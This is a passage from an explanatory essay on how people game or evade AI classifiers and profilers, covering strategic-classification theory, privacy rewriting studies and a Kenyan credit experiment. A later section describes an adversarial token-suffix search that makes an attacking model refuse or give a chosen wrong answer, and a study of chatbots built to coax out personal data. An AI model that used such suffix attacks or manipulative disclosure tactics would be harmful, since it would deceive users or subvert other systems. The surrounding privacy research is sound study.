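where β is the weight the rule gives to x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. The designer wants to know η. If γ is the same for everyone, the whole population shifts by the same amount and x reveals η exactly. Information is lost only when γ varies, and in the simplest case, where η and γ are uncorrelated, a larger β means a larger loss.

In the numerical example, m and both variances equal 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated. After people react to a rule with weight β, the weight that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + β²). The expected squared error has two parts, one from the information destroyed by manipulation and one from using the wrong weight for the remaining data.

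| Weight β | How a designer would arrive at it | Error from lost information | Error from wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignoring x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | anticipating people's reactions | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | retraining to the stable point | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | fitting data from before anyone reacted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A designer who ignores manipulation does no better than one who ignores the data. Retraining removes most of the damage, but the best rule gives x even less weight than retraining does. A weight of 0.68 fits the data best, so lowering it slightly adds almost no error, but it reduces manipulation enough to bring a real gain.

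However, the designer has to stick to 0.59 even though the resulting data would justify 0.74. Frankel and Kartik doubt that competitors would do this, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses ground to its rivals. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If one of them ignored stated ages, writers would probably keep lying because they would still have every other company's models to worry about. *A Mean-Field Stackelberg Game Approach for Obfuscation Adoption in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017) describes a more direct approach. The learner first decides whether to promise a large number of users some privacy so that they won't obscure the data that a model will learn from. The users then decide whether to obscure it, and the promise deters them only if they believe it.

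Frankel and Kartik assume that everyone wants a higher score and that responses are linear. People who only want to be misread may lie in both directions, which can be worse for the reader. If half the writers add ten years and half subtract ten, the average claim is right, but the remaining error has a standard deviation of ten years, twice as large as before.

### More readers, worse information

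Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that as the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game the system and less about their natural actions. As a result, showing the same behaviour to more observers can worsen the information that existing observers get.

The other gardeners on Dana's forum are existing observers of this kind. They use home towns to arrange seed swaps and give advice about frost, and Dana gave her real one until she learned that a chatbot could profile her. The linear model illustrates how large the effect can be. Let x = η + sγ, where s is the combined stakes from everyone who reads x, and let η and γ each have variance 1. With one observer and s = 0.5, x explains 80% of the variation in η. If a second observer adds another 0.5 to s, x explains 50% for both observers.

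### One phrase and 1,000 writers

Evasion can also change what a model infers about people who haven't changed how they write. Suppose 200 of 1,000 writers belong to group A, and 160 members and 80 outsiders use a certain phrase in their posts. Half of the 160 members then stop using it, and later 72 other outsiders start, perhaps to confuse profilers or because they like how it sounds.

| | Probability of A with the phrase | Probability of A without it | Variation in membership explained |
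|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody evades | 160/240 = 67% | 40/760 = 5% | 43% |
| 80 members drop the phrase | 80/160 = 50% | 120/840 = 14% | 11% |
| 72 outsiders also adopt it | 80/232 = 34% | 120/768 = 16% | 4% |

Before anyone evades, a model that answers "A" when the phrase appears and "not A" otherwise classifies 880 of the 1,000 writers correctly. After the members of A stop using the phrase, no rule based on it classifies more than 800 correctly, and a model could match that by answering "not A" every time.

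The 40 members who never used the phrase have changed nothing, but a well-informed model now assigns them triple the probability of being members. The probability also triples for the 648 outsiders who still don't use the phrase, which moves the model's estimate for them further from the truth. The 80 outsiders who always used the phrase benefit without doing anything, because their probability of being members falls from 67% to below 50%.

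A profiler that uses more than one cue can recover some of what it has lost. Suppose a second phrase is equally informative, occurs independently of the first within each group, and has gone unnoticed. Before the evasion, a writer who used only the second phrase had a 31% probability of belonging to A, because the absence of the first made membership less likely. After both changes, the probability is 60%, because so many members now avoid the first phrase that its absence means little. Dropping a single phrase therefore protects a writer less once many others have dropped it and the profiler has retrained.

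These new probabilities assume accurate labels. If the 80 members who dropped the phrase also deny their membership in their profiles, the labels will show only 40 members among the 768 writers without the phrase. The retrained model will correctly learn that the phrase has become weak evidence, but it will also learn from the false labels that a writer without the phrase has a 5% probability of being a member, when the true figure is 16%.

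### Noise at a known rate

Deliberate falsehood need not ruin a dataset. In 1965 S. L. Warner proposed randomized response, a survey method for sensitive questions in which chance decides whether a respondent tells the truth. In one version, each person privately uses a random device that tells her to answer truthfully with probability p and to give the opposite answer otherwise. If the true share of "yes" is π, the expected share of "yes" answers is

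λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

With π = 30% and p = 75%, λ is 22.5% + 17.5% = 40%. An analyst who knows p can reverse the calculation:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 30%.

The formula recovers the expected share exactly, although any one person's "yes" has only a 56% chance of being true. But dividing by 0.5 doubles any sampling error in λ, and the survey needs about 4.6 times as many respondents to be as precise as one with honest answers.

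Nobody assigns evasive writers a value of p, so the analyst may not know how often they lie. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the true share could be 40% (no lies), 37.5% (10% lies) or 17% (35% lies). The formula also assumes that the "yes" and "no" groups lie equally often, but people with something to hide presumably lie more. To make the correction work, a developer would have to estimate a separate lying rate for each group, for example from a sample of writers whose true details it can verify, and update those rates as habits changed.

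### Whether people know the rule

Most of this theory assumes that people know how the classifier works and respond in the best possible way. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, calls full knowledge of the rule a useful assumption but "far from the truth". The assumption is even less realistic for profiling, because nobody publishes a list of the words that reveal a person's home town, whereas a lender may publish the factors behind a credit score.

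Even people who can see the rule often respond badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative who was applying to college. An AI system would predict the result from two or four items, such as a resume and a cover letter, and a bar chart showed each item's true weight. Participants had ten hours to divide among the items. Each of the first four hours spent on an item added 5 points, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

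When the weights were equal, 21 of 27 participants found a best way to divide their time between two items, and 14 of 25 did so for four. When the weights differed, only 5 of 24 succeeded with two items and 1 of 24 with four. That last group spent, on average, about four hours too few on the most important item. Eighteen of them spent time on a LinkedIn profile, when the best choice was to spend none on it.

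If people hide information the way these participants tried to impress, they will spend effort on minor cues and leave the most revealing ones in place. This is a guess, because the groups were small and participants were trying to raise a score rather than hide information. Ebrahimi and colleagues also show theoretically that people's mistakes don't always help the designer. In some populations, many qualified people fall just short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it. Mistakes that vary from person to person also have the same effect as variation in gaming ability, which made the distortion impossible to undo in Frankel and Kartik's model.

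Hardt and colleagues considered keeping a classifier, such as a profiler, secret an unreliable way to prevent evasion, because outsiders can often work out its rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate the hidden rule from examples they can observe, then respond to their estimate. Podimata describes the paper's "price of opacity" as the difference between the designer's error with a hidden rule and with a published one, which can be positive or negative. Publishing the rule helps people game it, but it also lets the designer predict exactly what they will do.

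Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that hiding a classifier that keeps changing can make it err much more in the worst case. In their model, people can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The weight shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back in time (γ here measures memory, not gaming ability). Depending on the case, hiding the classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, or by the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same thing.

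Writers who have heard about last year's profiler are in a similar position, since they may avoid words that the current one no longer relies on. But these are worst-case results for yes-or-no decisions. In the model, the designer also learns each person's true label right after the decision, which a profiler's developer rarely does.

### Copying what worked for others

People who don't know the rule they are judged by can imitate someone who has already satisfied it. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) models people who copy another person's profile without knowing exactly what features they will end up with. In the model, the decision-maker may catch them.

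Imitation makes people's responses depend on one another. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) consider classifiers that must treat similar people alike. An applicant can succeed by becoming similar enough to someone the classifier has accepted, so her best move depends on which accepted people she can see. Lv and colleagues prove that the standard model, in which a response depends only on a person's own features and the rule, cannot represent this dependence. Their training method simulates the copying, randomly varies which accepted peers each person can see, and fits the classifier to the resulting data. In their experiments, the method made decisions about similar people more consistent.

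Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model how strategies with above-average payoffs spread by imitation over a longer period, both among loan applicants and among the banks that judge them. Good applicants, who would repay, can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their applications. Bad applicants can fake their details at low cost or improve their finances at a higher cost. Moderate banks can't detect faking. Strict banks reject fakers, but they also reject good applicants who haven't paid to strengthen their applications.

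In Couto and colleagues' model, when the population starts from an even mix, every bank becomes strict, every good applicant pays and every bad applicant fakes. The banks then classify everyone correctly, so their accuracy figures don't show that honest people are bearing the cost. If moderate banks can detect faking, then from 96% of starting points bad applicants end up improving their finances and good ones no longer have to pay. When strict banks tell rejected applicants how to qualify, the system sometimes cycles, as banks relax, faking spreads, banks tighten up and applicants go back to genuine improvement. Faster retraining can also lead to states in which faking prevails.

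Much of the benefit in this model comes from bad applicants becoming good ones. Dana has no such option, so if detection improved, she could only tell the truth, find a better disguise or say nothing.

Copying also works differently when the aim is to hide. A loan applicant can find out who got a loan, but a writer rarely knows whose disguise has fooled a profiler. She could test a draft on a chatbot, as Dana did with her old posts, or follow circulating advice. Earlier models that Couto and colleagues review suggest that imitation can reduce the harm to a classifier, because people who copy do not optimise for themselves. With evasive text, imitation could either reduce the harm or increase it. If a popular guide told everyone in Hull to say they lived in Bristol, the false claims would be concentrated on one town and do more damage there than if they were spread over fifty. They would also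 be easier to spot, since Bristol would suddenly appear to have far more gardeners than its size could explain.

### Writers and AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors have given many authors a reason to edit their writing to avoid being flagged. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models how such authors behave. In the model, a detector flags any text in which one attribute, such as the frequency of words like "delve", exceeds a threshold. Each author decides how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result, weighing the quality of the text against the penalty for being flagged and the effort of writing and editing.

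In this model, a detector never increases the attribute it detects, but it can increase AI use or make the text worse. Suppose an author's own prose contains enough suspicious words to get flagged. Without a detector, she writes for herself because the machine's draft has even more of them. With a detector, she has to edit out these words either way, so she starts from the machine's draft, which has better arguments. No penalty is severe enough to rule this out. In other cases, an author who would have produced a good text with AI help does more of the work herself to avoid a flag, and the text gets worse. A detector that flags polish also gives authors a reason to add typos.

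An author who is trying to avoid a flag wants a particular verdict, so she fits the standard model better than Dana does. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that authors know the exact threshold. An AI-written text is still AI-written after someone deletes "delve", so a developer who used such words to filter AI-written text out of a training set would miss more of it as authors learned to avoid them.

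Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in the abstracts of computer-science preprints from 2013 to 2025. They drew five samples of 3,000 abstracts per month and divided the period into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window they took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most and used a language model to sort them into style words and topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell in the 2022–2025 window than in any earlier one, while topic words showed a much smaller change. The timing is consistent with authors first picking up chatbot vocabulary and then learning to remove it, but also with newer chatbots using those words less often. Word counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

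## Surveys and experiments: how people write when an AI will judge or profile them

Experiments can show whether people present themselves differently when they expect a machine to judge them, because researchers choose at random which participants expect it. The largest set of these experiments uses job and college applications, where people want to impress whoever assesses them. There is less evidence about people who want to hide something.

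### The AI assessment effect

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They told some participants that an AI or an algorithm would assess them, and others that a person would. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

In several of the studies, the answers had no real consequences for participants. For example, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.00 among those who expected an AI to assess them and 5.59 among those who expected a person, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44).

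In four other studies, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. To give them a reason to care, the researchers truthfully told them that the result would decide who joined a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes can add up to anything from 10, if all four come first, to 26, if all four come last. In the first of these studies, with 1,789 people, the median sum was 16 when the assessor was an algorithm and 18 when it was a person. The effect size was r = 0.11, which isn't directly comparable with d.

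The table shows both kinds of result as the chance that a random person in the AI group comes across as more analytical than a random person in the human group. No effect would give 50%. The conversion from d assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Study | What depended on the answer | Reported effect | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined college application (513 people) | nothing | d = 0.44 | 62% |
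| Four variations on it (1,424) | nothing | d = 0.22 to 0.72 | 56–69% |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample (1,166) | nothing | d = 0.30 | 58% |
| Comparison with no assessment (1,138) | nothing | d = 0.26 | 57% |
| Freelancers on the job site Upwork (278) | a real job | d = 0.25 | 57% |
| Four ranking studies (about 8,800) | a place in a research pool | r = 0.06 to 0.15 | 54–59% |

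The effect persists when participants have something at stake, but it is small. The task may explain part of the gap between the hypothetical and incentivised studies, since ranking eight fixed attributes leaves less room for exaggeration than rating oneself. The Upwork study used a real job, but its evidence is limited because Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment. The freelancers who chose to apply for a job with an AI assessor may already have been more analytical.

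One study also asked a third group to describe themselves without any assessment. Their average score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting either assessor changed how people described themselves, but expecting an AI shifted the average more than twice as far. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would be accepted when they expected an AI assessor but not when they expected a human one. Some of this difference must be ordinary variation, because each person answered twice, at least four days apart.

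People may adjust their behaviour even when no one tells them an AI will assess them. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had just taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not said who or what would assess them, but most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, though the link was weak (r = 0.12).

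### Beliefs about what an AI rewards

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a popular belief that AI values analysis over feeling. To test this, they asked some participants to write why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and these participants then presented themselves much as they would to a human assessor. In another study, participants read that it was a mistake to think algorithms cannot process emotions, then wrote a reason why an algorithm might focus on emotions. They ranked the analytical attributes even lower than people with a human assessor did.

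Many people quit when they reached the writing task. In the first study, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to reconsider, so the true effect of challenging the belief could be smaller.

If people's beliefs about AI determine which way they slant their writing, the slant can change even if the models stay the same. A developer might measure the shift in one year's applications and subtract it from the next year's. That correction could make the data worse if the public had come to think of AI as warm and intuitive in the meantime.

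In Frankel and Kartik's model, a shift that is the same for everyone does not make the data less informative. The representative US study tested whether the shift varied with characteristics such as knowledge of AI, experience of job applications and personality. Only age had a clear influence. The effect was stronger among younger people and not detectable above about 62. This is mildly reassuring about differences between groups, but two people of the same age can still exaggerate by different amounts.

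In its statement about the research, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), the University of St.Gallen warns of a loss of diversity in thinking styles and personality. The experiments tested whether the average moved, which can happen without people becoming more alike. Exploratory results do hint at a broader change, as participants who expected an AI to assess them also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations.

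These findings apply only partly to someone like Dana. The participants wanted to be judged favorably, and they rated or ranked themselves instead of writing prose. The experiments therefore measured what people claimed about themselves rather than the cues in their writing, and an applicant who ranks logic first may still write exactly as before. Dana's posts also have human readers. When Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would assess them first but a person would make the final decision, the effect was about half as large. The median rank sum was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone.

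### Trying to block an inference

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, studied something closer to Dana's problem. They showed 240 US adults short texts from SynthPAI, a collection of invented online comments. Each of the 32 texts allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Each participant saw four texts and did three things with each:

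1. They rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight attributes.
2. They learned which attribute the text gave away and said how much that concerned them.
3. They rewrote the text to prevent the inference while keeping its meaning.

On average, participants recognised the exposed attribute in 48% of cases, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. The 48% figure overstates their ability, because someone who rated every attribute "likely" would score 100%. Wang and colleagues calculated a second score that gives equal weight to spotting the exposed attribute and ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58 on it, compared with 0.50 for someone who gave the same answer for every attribute.

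Participants' rewrites blocked the inference in only 27.6% of cases, even though participants now knew what they had to hide. ChatGPT blocked it in 50% of cases when given the same information and a simple instruction. Rescriber, a tool that finds and removes personal details, blocked it in 24% of cases when it replaced the details with placeholders and in 12% when it made them more general, counting only the texts in which it found something to change.

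Many participants changed the wrong words. In one text, a taxi driver said that people respected him "driving them around more" after he turned 30. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still identified the job. In another text, which praised an MBA, deleting "career-wise" did not hide the qualification, but replacing "MBA" with "my degree" did. ChatGPT made similar mistakes. In a story about the ghost of a king in Munich's Residenz palace, it changed the palace's name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, which were enough to identify the city. A participant who also removed those details managed to hide the city.

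To compare strategies, Wang and colleagues coded 124 rewrites, some of which used more than one strategy. They chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates in this sample are higher than for rewrites in general. The last column adjusts the odds to match the overall success rate of 27.6%, assuming that exactly half of the coded rewrites worked.

| Strategy | Share of coded rewrites | Success in the sample | Adjusted success |
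|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% | about 18% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% | about 40% |
| Making something more general | 19% | 67% | about 43% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% | about 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% | about 35% |

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. The differences in effectiveness among the other four strategies are not very reliable, since only 14 rewrites added ambiguity and only 12 added false or irrelevant details.

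A rewrite that fails to hide a personal detail may affect later training less than its author intended. The taxi driver's new sentence still links driving people around with the job, so a model trained on it can learn much the same thing, whereas successfully leaving the detail out would remove that example from the training data.

The share of false details is a poor guide to how often people would lie in their own posts. Participants were told to keep the meaning, which discouraged invention, but they were editing someone else's text, so a lie would not have caused them the trouble it could in a real conversation.

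### How many people protect themselves

Few chatbot users do much to protect their privacy. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 UK users for *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025). On average, participants had taken 1.4 of eight protective actions. In the sample, 27.0% had removed sensitive information from prompts, and 7.1% had opted out of having their chats used for training. Most did not know they could opt out, but 41 of the 61 who knew had not changed the setting.

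Neither figure measures lying. Someone who deletes an address from a prompt is only withholding information, and someone who opts out may still tell the chatbot the truth. The closest question in the survey was about signing up with an anonymous email address or a pseudonym, which was rare, and it didn't cover what people wrote afterwards.

Malki and colleagues' other results suggest one reason for the lack of effort. When asked about sharing information relevant to a task, 93.4% of participants were not at all willing to share bank details, but only 9.5% were not at all willing to share general demographics such as age and gender, which are among the attributes profilers infer. Nearly three quarters were at most slightly concerned about companies training models on their chats.

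Smaller studies also find that people mostly protect themselves by saying less. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), 11 participants avoided giving identifying details and nine tried to minimize the information they gave. Only three tried to conceal who they were, a category that included altering facts, making them more general and avoiding personal topics. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, which they might have strong reasons to lie about. Withholding information was again the most common precaution, mentioned by 15 participants. One participant had made a separate account to ask about period cramps.

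### Why people leave things out instead of lying

Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, asked ten computer-science students to think aloud while using a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one session, an on-screen panel flagged names, addresses and similar details before the students sent a message. They could then retract a detail (replace it with a label such as "[SSN]" for a social security number), fake it, or generalise it, such as by giving only the year of a date of birth. The sample is too small to show how common each choice is, but the students' reasons are informative.

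They retracted details that were very sensitive or that the chatbot didn't need. They generalised when part of a detail was useful. For example, one student kept the rough location of several addresses so that the chatbot could estimate travel times. Faking details appealed to those who wanted to preserve some context. One student thought that emails with no addresses might confuse the chatbot.

However, faking also created work. One student considered using false names but realised that they would appear in the chatbot's reply and he would have to change them back. The panel also gave every person the same false name, making them impossible to tell apart, and one student worried that an invented name might belong to a real person.

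These reasons apply to any lie told to a tool that is supposed to help. Someone who tells a chatbot that she is 58 may get pension advice meant for a 58-year-old. Leaving her age out does less harm, because the chatbot can give a general answer or ask. A participant in the health study accepted this trade-off, saying she gave general information and got general information in return. Dana's public posts are different because no reply depends on her age, but a false home town could still get her bad advice about frost.

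### Surveys that do find lying

Two companies report much higher rates of falsification. In Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI*, nearly one in three of 1,009 US adults said they had given an AI platform a fake name or birthday when asked for personal information. Millennials made up 52% of that sample. Malwarebytes' *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data* reports that 38% of respondents use fake or dummy data online whenever possible. Cloaked sells aliases and Malwarebytes sells security software, so both benefit if lying to websites seems normal.

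Even so, the results need not conflict with the academic studies. Cloaked asked about a name or birthday that someone may have entered once in a form, while Malwarebytes asked about the internet in general. A person could lie on every sign-up page and then describe their life accurately in hundreds of messages. Neither survey measured the share of false statements in ordinary prose, which would matter most for a language model trained on text.

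### People who tell chatbots more than they tell other people

Many people confide in chatbots despite doubting that the conversations are private. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey of 1,000 people who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, including simple entertainment. Such users make up 27% of US adults who use the internet. Of those surveyed, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and 73% agreed that they were open and honest with it, but only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that the conversations were private. The survey's margin of error was 3.68 percentage points.

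*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) includes some written answers with facts that a profiler might look for. One person uses AI to plan replies in conversations because they are autistic, which they don't usually mention. Others discuss miscarriages, debts, or their sexuality. Several declined to give an example, and one asked why they would tell a survey what they don't tell other people. Such people may be frank with a chatbot but evasive with researchers, so surveys could understate how often people are candid with AI as well as how often they lie to it.

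DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo offers a private chatbot service, Duck.ai, so it has a commercial interest in making people worry about what they tell its competitors. But its figure is close to Elon University's, even though DuckDuckGo asked a different question and surveyed a broader group of users.

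In the same survey, 53% of respondents did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. People who are unaware of this have no reason to falsify their chats because of it. They might start if they found out, since 58% said they were uncomfortable with the practice. But the UK participants who knew about the opt-out and ignored it suggest that people who are uncomfortable often don't act.

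A chatbot's manner also affects how much people disclose. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few avoided voice chats because they feared getting carried away, and some became suspicious when sympathetic language seemed to replace real help. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots built to ask for personal details in a trial with 502 people. These chatbots collected significantly more personal information than ordinary ones. The most effective offered sympathy and stories of other people's experiences, and participants saw them as hardly riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

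This candour mostly concerns private conversations, and we can learn little from it about public posts. If a developer trains on both, the chats could provide honest examples of attributes that people hide in public. How far they do so depends partly on which users opt out of having their chats used for training.

### Software that writes a false profile

Software can remove much of the effort that makes lying unattractive. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), in *IncogniText*, built an early system that rewrites a text so that it points to a chosen false attribute. A 30-year-old could ask it to make her sound 45. It works in a loop:

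1. One language model guesses the writer's age and explains which words gave it away.
2. If the guess is right, a second model receives the text, the explanation and the false age, and rewrites the revealing parts to fit the false age.
3. The first model guesses again. The loop ends when it gets the age wrong or when the system reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

On 525 synthetic conversations, this reduced an attacking model's average accuracy across eight attributes from 71.2% to 7.2%. On 196 examples from real Reddit posts, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 12.8%. The false target made most of the difference. In one comparison, the same loop left accuracy at 36.0% without a false target and at 9.5% with one.

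The best figure came from a test in which the same small model, Phi-3-small, both rewrote the text and attacked it. When other models rewrote the text, accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%. The models date from 2024, and a stronger attacker might succeed on more of the rewrites, as the strongest system did in Wen and Li's test on interviews.

By 2026 the tools had become more precise. Yan and colleagues built a system that finds the words a model pays most attention to when it guesses an attribute, and has a model spell out the reasoning from those words to the guess. A rewriting model uses both to edit the text. A second component only adds a short string of tokens to the end of the text. It searches for a string that makes the attacking model begin its answer with "I" and continue with a refusal, such as "I cannot answer that." Some models follow instructions so closely that they still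 produce a guess, so a variant searches for a string that makes them give a particular wrong answer, for example "male" for a woman.

The combined system reduced accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. Only the rewriting can be used on closed models such as GPT-4o, because the search needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token.

The two components would have different effects on training data. An added string can stop one model from answering while leaving every cue in the text, so a new model trained on that text could still learn from the cues. Rewriting towards a false attribute changes the cues. Dana left "tenfoot" in her posts when she claimed to be from Bristol, and a model could detect the mismatch. Software might replace the word with "back alley" and change her memory of exam results in 2011 to one from the summer of the 1984 Olympics. Her cues would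 then match her claims, and a later model would have much less evidence that either was false.

### How a false value can reveal the true one

Frikha and colleagues point out a weakness in their method. In their experiments, the software always picked a false value, so someone who reads many of a person's posts could work out the true one from its absence.

Suppose the software distinguishes low, middle and high incomes, and a writer has a middle income. For each post, the software picks low or high at random. After five posts, there is a 94% chance that both have appeared, in which case a reader who knows about the software can infer that the writer's income is in the middle. If there were only two levels, a single post would reveal the true one, while with ten it would take about 25 posts on average for all nine false levels to appear.

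The same weakness would let a developer recover the true share of each income level in a whole population. If every writer used this software, all the posts pointing to a given level would come from writers at other levels who had been assigned to it. In the three-level case, if a share λ of posts point to a level, its true share is 1 − 2λ. For example, if 20% of posts point to a low income, 60% of the writers have a low income. A developer could use this formula only if it knew which posts had gone through the software, and a mixture of altered and honest posts would need a different correction.

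Frikha and colleagues suggest choosing the value at random from all the possibilities, including the true one. If each is equally likely, the chosen value reveals nothing about the writer, and no formula can recover the true share of writers with each value. They also suggest Warner's randomized response, which would let a developer estimate those shares if the developer knew the probability that the true value was chosen.

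A writer could instead choose one false value and keep it, as Dana does with the age 58. If there are more than two possible values, no single value then stands out because she never uses it. This is safer for her but worse for training, because a consistent false age looks true, whereas a model might learn to distrust posts that contradict each other about her age.

### Which distortions are likely

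People are most likely to respond to profiling by leaving information out, because this takes little effort and rarely spoils the answer they want from a chatbot. If some groups leave out more than others, the resulting training data can mislead a model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 writers are unemployed, and that half of them stop mentioning their work status, as do a tenth of the 900 who have jobs. Among the writers who still mention it, 50 out of 860, or 5.8%, are unemployed, instead of 10%. Checking the remaining statements for lies would not reveal the problem, because they are all true.

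When an AI decides whether people get something they want, such as a job, they are more likely to shift their self-descriptions modestly towards a common ideal than to leave things out. Developers could correct for much of that shift if they had comparable descriptions from people nobody was assessing, as in the study with three groups, and if they repeated the measurement as beliefs about AI changed.

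Machine paraphrase could become common because it is easy and even a simple request to ChatGPT worked better than most people's own efforts. Nobody appears to have measured how many people use it against AI profiling. An ordinary paraphrase may leave the revealing facts in place and mainly make the style more uniform. Software that rewrites text to suggest a false attribute is more harmful to later models, even if far fewer people use it.

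Outright lies seem to be concentrated in names, birthdays and other form fields. They therefore do less damage to a language model that learns from the text of posts than to a profiler that uses those fields as self-reported labels. A typical writer in Dana's position would probably give the forum a false birthday when she signed up, stop mentioning where she lives, and keep complaining about the tenfoot.

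## Experiments: people gaming a credit score and a recommender

Someone who wants to mislead a model has to know or guess which details it uses. Most of the theory assumes that people know, but the participants who tried to block inferences from short texts often changed the wrong words. A field experiment in Kenya compared people who could see a model's rule with people who had to guess it. It also measured how easy each behaviour is to manipulate and how much people differ in their ability to manipulate it, both of which Frankel and Kartik's model takes as given.

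### An app that paid people for looking rich

For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2026, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated digital credit. Digital lenders use records of a person's phone use to decide how much to offer them. These loans are popular in Kenya, and people game them. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

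Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app simply paid people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who first answered questions about their income and other personal details and took a reasoning test. The app then recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery. Over the following months, participants faced three kinds of weekly payment:

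- **Control weeks.** The app paid a fixed amount whatever people did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
- **Simple weeks.** The app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few participants lost money for a behaviour instead.
- **Complex weeks.** In the last part of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners. The payment rose gradually with the app's prediction.

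For each target in the complex weeks, the researchers trained two models, both linear formulas with at most three features. They fitted the standard model to behaviour in the control weeks using LASSO, a common method that drops weak features. The robust model allowed for how people would change their behaviour in response to its formula. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula, with a calculator that showed what they would earn for different amounts of each behaviour.

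### The cost of changing a behaviour

Suppose that a rule pays β cents for each unit of some behaviour, and that moving Δ units away from what a person would naturally do costs her ½cΔ² cents in effort, money or annoyance. Each further step then costs more than the last. She gains βΔ − ½cΔ² overall, which is largest when β − cΔ = 0, or Δ = β/c. So

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + β/c.

The researchers could estimate c for each behaviour by comparing people's natural behaviour in control weeks with their response to a known β in simple weeks. To account for differences between people, they divided c by a personal gaming ability, γ, which makes the shift γβ/c. This is Frankel and Kartik's equation with 1/c as the ease of manipulation.

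| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Extra per week for a reward of 1¢ each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of an evening call, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

People could change their texting more easily than their calling, and their outgoing calls more easily than their incoming ones. Simple counts were also easier to change than patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day. The estimates of how hard each behavior is to change are not fully comparable, because they use different units, such as seconds of talking and number of calls. The very high estimates mean only that people barely responded to the reward. Even the estimates for texts are rough. In a direct comparison, people offered 1¢ per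 text sent 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.

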